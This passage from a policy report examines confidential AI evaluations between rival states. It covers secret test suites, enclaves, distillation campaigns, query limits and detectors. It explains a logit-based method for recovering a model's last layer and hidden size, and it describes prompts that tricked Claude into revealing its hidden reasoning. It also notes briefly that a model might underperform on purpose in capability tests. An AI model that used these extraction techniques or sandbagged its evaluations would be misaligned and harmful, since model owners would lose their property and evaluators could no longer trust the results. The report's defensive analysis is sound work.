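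Anthropic says the agency needed to keep some information classified, while the company needed to protect its users' data. They therefore tested the classifier on artificial conversations. The agency supplied example prompts, Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases from them, and the agency checked whether the classifier had judged them correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts and 96% accuracy, which would mean about a dozen mistakes.

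That accuracy applies only to the indicators the agency was willing to share. If the agency held back its most sensitive ones, the test can't show how the classifier handles a conversation about them, and Anthropic has no way to find out. The arrangement also relied on trust between an American agency and an American company. A rival state that received the same list would learn which indicators the agency looks for and could tell its own people to avoid them.

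For tests that use classified material, the United States brings the model into a classified environment. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with developers that support such testing. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and experts from across government take part. The Decoder reports that the center has done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Bucknall and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute has worked with government experts to assess the capabilities that matter most to national security.

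This works because a company can hand its model to its own government, or to a friendly one, without expecting harm. China would not send an unreleased model to a classified American facility, nor would the United States send one to Beijing. Rivals have no facility that both trust, so a confidential evaluation between them exposes the questions to risks that domestic testing avoids.

### How much a rival could guess anyway

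One could object that most of this is no secret. Any competent government can list the main routes to a chemical weapon, and WMDP shows which knowledge academic experts consider close to hazardous. Companies publish their safety frameworks and reports on the misuse they have seen. MLCommons publishes the types of hazard that AILuminate covers. A state might reasonably assume that its rivals have already worked out what it fears, and in that case a leaked topic list would do it almost no harm.

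The objection holds up quite well for broad topics, since everyone already knows that governments worry about nerve agents. The objection is much weaker for the text of test items. Public sources can show a rival the common worries, but a secret suite also contains whatever its author knows and others don't. Confirmation can be valuable too, because a rival that suspects a certain step is the hard one may save years if an official test is designed on the same assumption.

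The NNSA insisted on keeping some information from Anthropic, which shows that the agency didn't regard everything it knew as public. This doesn't prove that a leak would do much harm, because officials have to follow classification rules even when a rival already knows the secret. There seems to be no public case of one state learning another's secrets from an AI test, so both sides are relying on what seems plausible.

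Secrecy can also make the test itself worse. After an audit by the evaluator METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Outsiders can't spot bad questions in a suite they never see. Bucknall and colleagues suggest matching secrecy to the subject, keeping national-security tests private and others more open. For a single suite, this would mean hiding the items that hold real secrets and doing little to protect the rest.

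### Ways to make a leak worth less

**Public stand-in questions.** An evaluator can replace its secret questions with harmless ones that test closely related knowledge, as WMDP does. If these leak, the rival learns almost nothing. But a model can know the surrounding science and lack the crucial step, or the reverse. Public questions also end up in training data, which has the effects that Qin and colleagues measured. An evaluator could test how well scores on the stand-ins predict scores on the secret questions by running both on domestic models. The prediction would hold for ordinary models, but not for a model whose owner had trained it specifically on the stand-ins or trained it to fail them.

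**Decoy items.** The evaluator can also hide its real questions among questions it doesn't care about. In the example above, 40 of the 100 items concerned power grids. If the other 60 cover four topics, the evaluator needs 100 decoys to bring every topic up to 40, which doubles the length of the test. The enclave can discard the decoys before it calculates the score, so the score stays as accurate. The list of decoys must be in the evaluator's encrypted data rather than in the scoring code, because the owner reads that code before approving it.

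If the decoys count towards the score, they make it less informative. Suppose two models get 30% and 50% of the real items right, and both get 90% of an equal number of decoys right. Their overall scores are 60% and 70%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 10. Good decoys are also hard to write, because they have to convince the rival's experts. A decoy that pointed to a dangerous and little-known method would be worse than the leak it was meant to cover. None of the evaluations described so far is known to have used decoys.

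**Tests written by a third party.** In the 2026 pilot, AVERI used prompts that MLCommons had collected, so a leak would have exposed the concerns of an industry consortium rather than a government. Bucknall and colleagues go further and propose letting a neutral intermediary see the whole evaluation, though they expect model owners to resist giving up control. An outside author has no classified knowledge, so its test may miss the dangers that governments worry about most. States could contribute secret items to a common pool, but the intermediary would then hold every state's secrets. Pooling also doesn't hide who contributed an item if only two states take part, because each can recognise its own items and attribute the rest to the other. With five or six contributors, attributing items is much harder.

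**Separate suites for rivals.** An evaluator can withhold its best questions from a rival and write another suite for testing the rival's models. The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, did something similar when they tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private set off the company's servers. A government that did this would lose only the second suite in a leak. But 60% on one suite may not mean the same as 60% on another, so the evaluator would have to calibrate the two on models that it can test freely. If each suite has 50 items, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points. The evaluator could put some questions in both suites to make scores easier to compare, but a leak of the rival's suite would then expose those questions too.

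## How much of a model can an evaluator copy from its answers?

If the release contains the model's answers, the evaluator can use them to copy the model. It could try to work out the weights, but researchers have recovered only a small part of any commercial model's weights from its answers. It could also use distillation, which means training another model on the answers until that model responds in much the same way. Distillation is an ordinary way to train models, and US companies accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models on a huge scale.

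### Recovering weights from token scores

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered part of the weights of commercial OpenAI models through the same interface that paying customers used. Their attack exploits the last step of the model's calculation. Before writing each token, a language model condenses everything it has computed into a list of up to several thousand numbers, called the hidden state. It multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 tokens. If the hidden state is $g$, a list of $h$ numbers, and the matrix is $W$, the scores are $z = Wg$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

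The attack works because the hidden state is much shorter than the list of scores. Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the vocabulary had three tokens with scores $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. An outsider who saw the scores (2, 3, 5), (1, 4, 5) and (6, 1, 7) would notice that the last score is always the sum of the others, and could conclude that only two numbers lie behind the three scores. In a real model the pattern is too complicated to spot by eye, but standard linear algebra finds it:

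1. The attacker sends the model $n$ random prompts, with $n$ larger than $h$, and collects the full list of scores for each.
2. The lists become the columns of a matrix $Q$. Each column is $W$ times some hidden state, so $Q = WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the hidden states. However many prompts the attacker sends, $Q$ can't have more than $h$ independent columns.
3. A singular value decomposition, $Q = U\Sigma V^\top$, sorts the variation in the columns into independent directions and measures the size of each. After the first $h$ directions, the sizes drop sharply to the level of rounding error. Counting the large ones gives $h$.
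4. The part of $U\Sigma$ that belongs to the large values equals $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. The attacker therefore has the last layer, up to a linear change.

No number of queries can determine $G$, because a model with last layer $WG$ and hidden states $G^{-1}g$ would produce the same scores, $WGG^{-1}g = Wg$.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could use the most likely token as a reference, $R$, and add a large bias $B$ to four others to push them into the top five. A token's log-probability $y$ is its score $z$, plus any bias, minus a term that is the same for every token. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels that term, so $z_i - z_R = y_i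 - y_R - B$ for each biased token $i$. Each query gave four scores relative to $R$'s, and the attacker could repeat the query with other tokens.

Finding a model's hidden size $h$ takes slightly more than $h$ prompts, and the scores of slightly more than $h$ tokens for each prompt. For a hidden size of 1,536, that is about 590,000 queries if each query returns four scores. OpenAI gave permission for the attack on five of its models and confirmed that every hidden size it found was correct. The table gives the costs at the time.

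| OpenAI model, January 2024 | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published, at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published, at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

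In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and estimated the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA, it has about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer. The hidden size is more informative because it often correlates with the model's total size, which OpenAI and Google kept secret.

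Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) says that the queries the attack relied on are no longer available for major models.

### What later attacks have added

Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last step, so all hidden states lie on a sphere. Multiplying by $W$ stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and an attacker who works out its exact shape can narrow the unknown $G$ down to a rotation. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, did this for a model with 1 million weights and a hidden size of 64. The method needs about $h^2/2$ lists of scores, where $h$ is the hidden size,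 or 8.4 million for a hidden size of 4,096. They estimated that collecting enough scores at OpenAI's September 2025 prices would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a hypothetical 70-billion-weight model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. They roughly extrapolated that the calculation for a model of that size would then take thousands of years on 64 processors. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) still describes the resources required as high in practice, though it notes that they grow only polynomially with the size of the model.

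Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the last layer. Later research has reached deeper only with access that no ordinary customer has. Attention is the part of a model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved that an attacker can recover the weights of a single attention head if it can feed in any numbers and read the exact result. Commercial models have many heads in each layer, and the paper also proves that different weights can then produce identical outputs.

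Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, got further with an inner layer of small image classifiers. With 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of the layer's input weights with an average alignment above 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. They then built a substitute layer, and the classifier containing it agreed with the original on more than 92% of images. But they had to know the architecture, send numbers straight into the layer and read its raw output.

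Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that missing information stops these attacks, so better methods wouldn't help. In a toy model, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in an inner matrix without affecting any output. This single example doesn't prove that the same holds for commercial models.

This is mostly reassuring for the model's owner, because no known method lets an evaluator recover the weights from text alone. An evaluator that wants to study the model's internals is in a position closer to that of Hasan and Vassilev, so the owner should count raw numbers from inner layers as part of the release.

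The hidden size is harder to protect in an enclave, because the evaluator's code runs next to the model and doesn't pay for each query. If that code can read token scores, it can do the whole calculation inside the enclave and report only the answer. A hidden size of up to 8,192 takes 13 bits, which two whole-number scores from 0 to 100 can carry, so an output budget wouldn't stop it from leaving. A budget would stop the last layer, which for babbage-002 takes up about 2.5 billion bits, nearly 80 times as much as 20 sets of full transcripts.

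The owner can avoid the problem by giving the test code only the tokens the model chooses. The owner also has to withhold the bias setting, because Carlini and colleagues recovered scores without log-probabilities by raising and lowering the biases until the model's choice of token changed. This took only 3.7 queries per score.

### Copying behaviour

An evaluator that wants a model as good as the owner's doesn't need the same weights. In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to write the same answers. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to minimise

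$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This sum is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

Token probabilities make each answer more useful for copying a model. Text alone gives the student only the token the teacher picked, which is at most about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The full list of probabilities also gives the student the probability the teacher assigned to every alternative. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers determines the whole list, so at 16 bits per number the list can carry up to about 65,000 bits.

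Written reasoning is usually the most valuable part of a transcript. The answer to a competition mathematics problem may be a number below 1,000, which carries about 10 bits of information and shows nothing about the method. A 2,000-token reasoning trace gives the student model much more to imitate, including the teacher's choice of approach, its checks and the points where it gave up on an idea.

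Anthropic's 2026 accounts of distillation show how much other developers want models' written reasoning. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to them. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes a prompt that told Claude it was in a debugging session and should repeat its reasoning character for character. Anthropic now has its models summarise their reasoning, which makes it less useful for training other models.

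According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade other answers against a rubric. A grade contains only a few bits, but a developer can use many grades as rewards to train its own model. An evaluation that uses the tested model as a judge could therefore supply useful training material even if the enclave releases only the grades.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, signs in the infrastructure they used and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. In Moonshot's case, the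 metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of running a larger campaign. SCSP, a US think tank on technology and national security, gives the figures for all four companies in its October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|
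| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers on politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

New models seem especially attractive targets. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

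Other US companies made similar accusations. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that Chinese companies were collecting its models' answers through unauthorised resellers. The same month, Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

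In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI endorsed and extended the accusations. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, the four in the table plus StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also claim that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

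### The dispute over how much distillation contributed

Tom's Hardware reports that China has publicly rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI. Neither that article nor Computer Weekly's includes a reply from the accused companies. SCSP reports that Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about the supply of chips.

The volumes are Anthropic's own figures, and SCSP describes them as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for the export controls it has long supported.

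The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1, so GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mistake doesn't disprove the campaigns, but it is a reason not to rely on the details of the list.

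It is much harder to tell how far distillation improved the Chinese models. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". Few would dispute this if the exchanges took place, but it leaves open how much of the gain came from engineering and how much from distillation. SCSP, which wants the United States to act against distillation, acknowledges real Chinese engineering advances and warns that benchmark scores can't separate these from the effects of copying.

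SCSP's own chart gives some reason to doubt how much copying helped Chinese companies catch up. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. By SCSP's approximate reading, the gap between the best US and Chinese models shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, with DeepSeek's R1. The agencies say R1 was trained on distilled answers, so the chart partly fits their account. But the gap widened to about 9 points by November 2025, while the alleged campaigns were under way. The Chinese companies might have fallen even further behind without the copying. Only the accused companies could test this directly, by training the same model with and without the distilled answers.

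Critics also question whether US companies can fairly complain. Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model, among others, to generate early training data.

### Why 2,000 answers can be enough

A typical evaluation is far smaller than these campaigns. The 100-item test from the earlier example, run 20 times, yields 2,000 answers. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest that Anthropic described, was at least 75 times as large, and Alibaba's was over 14,000 times as large. The evaluation also covers only 100 different questions, and 20 versions of one model probably give very similar answers to the same question.

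Two projects from 2025 show that training on a small set of answers can change a model a great deal. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers written by a Google Gemini model. The trained model outscored OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. In *LIMO*, Ye and colleagues got similarly strong results by training the same Alibaba model on 817 examples. By this standard, 2,000 transcripts with full reasoning are more than enough to change a model a great deal.

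These training sets took more work to build than their size suggests, however. Muennighoff and colleagues first collected Gemini's reasoning on about 59,000 questions, then picked 1,000 that were hard and varied. Training on a random 1,000 worked less well. An evaluator could do some of this selection in advance by writing only hard, varied questions. If the model ran in an enclave, its owner couldn't see that the evaluator had done this.

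Ye and colleagues argue that their examples worked because the Alibaba model had already learned a great deal of mathematics in its original training. When they trained an older model from the same family on the same examples, it did far worse. A thousand examples seem to teach a capable model to work through problems at length and check its work, using knowledge it already has, but they can't teach it a field it doesn't know.

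The danger depends on who the evaluator is. A small research institute without a strong model of its own could do little with 2,000 answers. A state whose companies have models almost as good as the owner's could use the answers to bring out latent abilities in those models. The answers are most valuable if the tested model is unreleased, because the state then can't get them through resellers.

A limit on the number of answers, designed to prevent copying, would not protect against a single transcript that explains how to make a nerve agent, because a chemist can learn the method by reading it.

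### Which evaluations expose the most

A multiple-choice test with four options is about as safe as an evaluation can be. If the model gives only a letter for each question, 100 answers carry at most 200 bits and 20 runs carry at most 4,000, which is too little to train a useful copy of a large model.

Long agent runs, in which a model works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, are at the other extreme. If each run produced 500,000 tokens, 2,000 runs would produce a billion. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 150 million tokens at 1,000 tokens each, though nobody has published their real length. Agent runs also contain the coding, tool use and long tasks that most of the alleged campaigns were after. The enclave could report only whether each task succeeded, but evaluators often need the transcripts to tell whether a model failed because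 it lacked the ability or because a tool broke.

Any evaluation that releases text is riskier if the text includes the model's reasoning, but owners will find that reasoning awkward to withhold. In a dangerous-capability test, the reasoning may show that the model is underperforming on purpose, so an evaluator from a rival state has a good argument for seeing it. Code inside the enclave could check the reasoning and release only a finding, but the two sides would have to agree on what the code checks for.

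Evaluators have less need for token probabilities, since they can grade most tests from the text. If a scoring method does need them, the enclave can use them internally and discard them. Even a short list of these probabilities can reveal more than the answer does. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), the scores of just the 20 most likely tokens were enough to predict, better than chance, features of the input that the model hadn't been asked about. If the scores reach the model's owner, they could also reveal features of the evaluator's secret test, because the test is the input.

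Some evaluators also want to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they supply. This can show what a model would do if someone stole it and removed its safeguards. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists removing a model's safety training and implanting new behaviour among the typical aims of attackers who can fine-tune it. In an evaluation, fine-tuning would also let the evaluator undo protections against copying. For example, the evaluator could train a model that summarises its reasoning to write it out in full, or train it to pack as much information as possible into each answer. The owner can insist that the fine-tuned weights stay in the enclave and disappear when it shuts down, but the answers the model gives before then still need their own limit.

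## How can an evaluator's queries be limited and checked without showing them to the model owner?

Companies that sell access to a model catch copying largely by reading the questions and looking for patterns, since a single question is little evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back up its findings with complete reasoning. Any customer might send it, but it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The model owner can't look for such patterns in a confidential evaluation, because the enclave keeps the questions secret.

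The 2026 procedure gives the owner control over the evaluator's code but not over the evaluator's questions. Trask and colleagues don't describe a limit on the number of questions or a check for extraction. The procedure could include both, because software in the enclave can read the questions without showing them to the owner.

### Counting questions and tokens

The public part of the approved code can include a short routine that is the only way to reach the model. Whenever the evaluator's code sends a question, the routine adds one to a counter, cuts the answer off at an agreed length and adds that length to a running total. When either total reaches its limit, the routine blocks further questions. The attestation report shows the owner that the enclave is running this routine. Like the counter for an output budget, these totals must persist through a shutdown.

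Query limits are still needed with an output budget, because the evaluator's code can ask far more questions than it releases answers to. Hidden code could ask tens of thousands of questions and keep only the most useful 1,000, as in the s1 paper, and the release would look like that of an ordinary small test.

The number of questions and the number of tokens the model writes both need limits. The model computes a new list of token scores for every token it writes, so a few long answers could give code that can read those scores the thousands of lists it needs to find the model's hidden size.

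The routine can also reject any question that isn't in the test file the evaluator uploaded at the start. This stops hidden code from writing new questions in response to earlier answers, for example by asking the model to explain a useful answer in more detail. This check wouldn't work for agent tasks, where each step depends on the one before.

### How many questions a test needs

The owner can use statistics to judge whether a requested limit is reasonable. Suppose the test has $n$ items and the evaluator puts each one to the model $m$ times. If the items are a sample from a larger subject, the standard error of the score, as a measure of the model's ability in that subject, is

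$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the items differ in difficulty for the model, and $\sigma_w^2$ measures how much its success on the same item varies between tries. Repeating the questions shrinks only $\sigma_w^2/m$. The table uses the 100-item test and assumes that the model gets half its answers right and that both variances are 0.125.

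| Answers per item | Total questions | Standard error for the whole subject | Standard error for these 100 items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 500 | 3.9 points | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 2,000 | 3.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3.6 points | 0.4 points |

An evaluator that wants to know how good the model is at chemistry gains almost nothing by going beyond 500 questions and would do better to write more items. The case for 2,000 is stronger if it is comparing two versions of a model on the same items, because much of the difference in difficulty then cancels out and the last column matters more.

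Tests of dangerous capabilities can justify many more queries. Someone trying to make a weapon can ask repeatedly, so it matters if the model gives a working answer even 1% of the time. Twenty tries have only an 18% chance of producing such an answer, and about 300 are needed for a 95% chance. For 100 items, that means 30,000 queries, enough to be useful to someone collecting training data. The two sides could allow these queries but release only the number of successes for each item.

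Token limits need similar care, because a model that runs out of tokens halfway through its reasoning will look less capable than it is. The evaluator can run the test on models it already has, see how long their answers are and ask for a limit well above that. A separate, much lower limit can then apply to the text that leaves the enclave.

### How detectors recognise copying

Limits control how much the evaluator can ask, but a careful evaluator can fit 1,000 well-chosen training questions under almost any reasonable limit. To catch this, the enclave would need a detector that checks the content of the questions.

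*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and Marchal, 2018) describes an early detector for image classifiers and other small models. It raises an alarm when the pattern of a customer's consecutive queries departs from normal use. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA measures the distances between queries and uses the Shapiro-Wilk test to check how closely they follow a bell curve. Attackers at the time mixed real images with synthetic ones, which distorted the curve. Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA caught every earlier attack with no false positives, but according to *D-ADD* it may miss an attacker whose images come from the same distribution as ordinary ones.

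A detector like this could easily misjudge a secret test. Asking the same 100 questions 20 times produces many distances of exactly zero, which looks nothing like a bell curve, so the detector could flag it, while 2,000 varied questions chosen to train a rival model might pass.

Companies that sell access to language models now also look for links between accounts. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and shares warning signs with other providers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. An enclave has a single evaluator whose identity is known, so links between accounts don't help and the detector has to rely on the content of the queries.

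### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

The most detailed recent account of a working defence is *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), in which Anthropic says it has cut the amount of data that distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%. The defences mainly protect Claude's written reasoning.

Some measures restrict how reasoning can move between conversations and accounts. Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface receive its reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which they send back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how attackers exploited this by editing the earlier part of the conversation to make Claude decrypt the block and print its contents. The interface now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a block have changed. This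 applies to everyone on the newest models, but only to accounts created since 31 August on slightly older ones, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts. On several models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so distillers can't easily move their transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning, and it punishes persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries, as The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports. Two-stage classifiers typically run a light check on everything and a more careful one on whatever looks suspicious, which can save a lot of compute. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a two-stage system against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model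 into ignoring its safeguards) adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the version before it. With a similar overhead, a detector would add little compute to an evaluation in an enclave.

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic measured this itself on its own platform, and that the drop doesn't show that distillers have given up or aren't using other providers. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Zhipu did switch to an older Claude model and another company's model when the safeguards spoiled its attempts on Claude Fable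 5. Anthropic also admits that it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the defences, and a state would be capable of one.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a similar improvement in the company's own automated tests. Attacks that tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones.

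Hiding the reasoning may not be enough. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers usually test such defences too early, straight after distillation, whereas real attackers would go on to train the copy with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. The paper reports that, with this extra step, data that is easy to get from current commercial services improved a model's reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. It also suggests that defences covering whole batches of requests might work better. An enclave is a good place to try this because it holds the complete test before it releases any answers.

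### A detector inside the enclave

A detector could use the 2026 procedure for approving code, as follows:

1. The owner supplies a detector, and the evaluator reviews it along with the rest of the owner's code.
2. Once both sides approve it, the enclave records its fingerprint, so that the owner can't swap in another version between runs.
3. The evaluator uploads the test, and the detector reads every question before the model answers any of them.
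4. If the detector finds no sign of extraction, the evaluation goes ahead. Otherwise, the enclave stops and sends both sides a flag that doesn't identify the questions responsible.

The published accounts of the 2024 and 2026 pilots don't mention anything like this.

The flag has two possible values, so it leaks at most 1 bit about the test per run. If the detector is deterministic and reads only the questions, running the same test on 20 versions of the model gives the same flag every time, so the total is still at most 1 bit. If the detector also reads the answers, the flag could change with each version and leak up to 20 bits over the 20 runs. A separate flag for each of the 100 questions would leak up to 100 bits in a single run.

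The owner writes the detector and so chooses what that one bit reveals. A dishonest owner could supply a detector that raises the flag whenever the test mentions a particular nerve agent. If the owner could change the detector between runs, it could ask a new yes-or-no question about the test each time, as Alice did with Bob's fortune.

The evaluator therefore needs to know what the detector looks for, but the owner has good reason to hide this, because an evaluator that knows the rules can write training questions that avoid them. If the detector is a neural network, reading its code wouldn't be enough anyway, because its behaviour depends on its weights. The evaluator could instead try the detector on harmless questions, and on dangerous ones it doesn't mind revealing, to check that the detector flags only signs of copying. The owner would have to limit these trials, because an evaluator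 could otherwise test one trick after another. CNN Chile reports that one laboratory did this to Claude, sending 12,000 requests that each used a different trick for extracting its reasoning.

Two companies could probably agree on a detector that a third company had built and both had tested. Rival states would find it harder to agree on one, because each would suspect the builder. They could instead use simple public rules, such as a ban on asking the model to repeat its hidden reasoning. These rules would catch only careless copying, but they would give the owner little opportunity to spy on the test.

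### False alarms on dangerous questions

An honest test of dangerous capabilities looks a lot like distillation, which is an attempt to copy a model by training another model on its outputs. Anthropic lists the signs of distillation as a huge volume of prompts in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is especially valuable for training. A 100-item chemistry test run 20 times is small, but it is narrow, repetitive, and full of hard questions that call for careful reasoning.

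Anthropic's false-positive rate of less than 0.1% applies to queries from its own customers, most of whom never ask about nerve agents. Even if the rate held for each question in a secret test, 2,000 questions would produce up to two false alarms on average. If the alarms were independent and the rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of at least one would be 86%. At that rate, a rule that stopped the evaluation at the first alarm would stop most honest evaluations.

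The enclave could raise the flag only after several alarms. With an average of two false alarms per evaluation, ten or more would occur by chance in about 1 evaluation in 20,000. But alarms on repeated questions aren't independent, because a detector that gives a false alarm on a question will probably do so all 20 times. The enclave should therefore count each question only once. If it raised the flag when three or more of the 100 questions set off an alarm, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would stop fewer than 1 honest evaluation in 5,000. If the rate on dangerous chemistry were 5%, the same rule would stop 88% of them.

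The two sides could measure the detector's real alarm rate on the 3,668 public questions in WMDP. If it raised no alarms, they could be 95% confident that its rate on such questions was below about 0.08%. That result would be only a rough guide to a secret test, whose questions may be more dangerous and may ask for written answers instead of multiple-choice ones.

It is harder to measure how often the detector would miss real copying. Anthropic's figures are for campaigns that generate millions of responses, and they don't show whether its classifier would detect 1,000 good training questions presented as a chemistry test. Many of those questions might also be reasonable test items, and no detector can determine from the text how the evaluator will later use the answers.

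### Sealed logs, outside reviewers and proofs

The two sides could also check the queries only if something goes wrong. The enclave would encrypt a log of every question and answer, and include the log's fingerprint in its signed report so that nobody could replace the log unnoticed. It would split the decryption key so that opening the log required the consent of both sides, or of one side and a neutral party.

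A sealed log of the queries can't take back answers the evaluator has already received, so it works mainly as a deterrent. If both sides must consent to opening the log, an evaluator with something to hide can refuse. Bringing in a neutral party solves this, but then the evaluator could lose its whole test over a false accusation.

Opening a small random sample of the questions after each evaluation would limit the damage. If 20 of the 100 questions were meant to collect training data, opening five at random would have a 68% chance of revealing at least one of them. An honest evaluator would have to disclose five questions each time, or about 8,000 bits.

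*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes something similar for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. An attested record would let applicants and auditors check that the agency used the model it had declared, without revealing the evaluation procedure. The paper says that separate audits and human reviewers would still have to judge the quality of the evaluation. Similarly, a sealed log can prove which questions the evaluator asked, but someone still has to decide whether they were honest.

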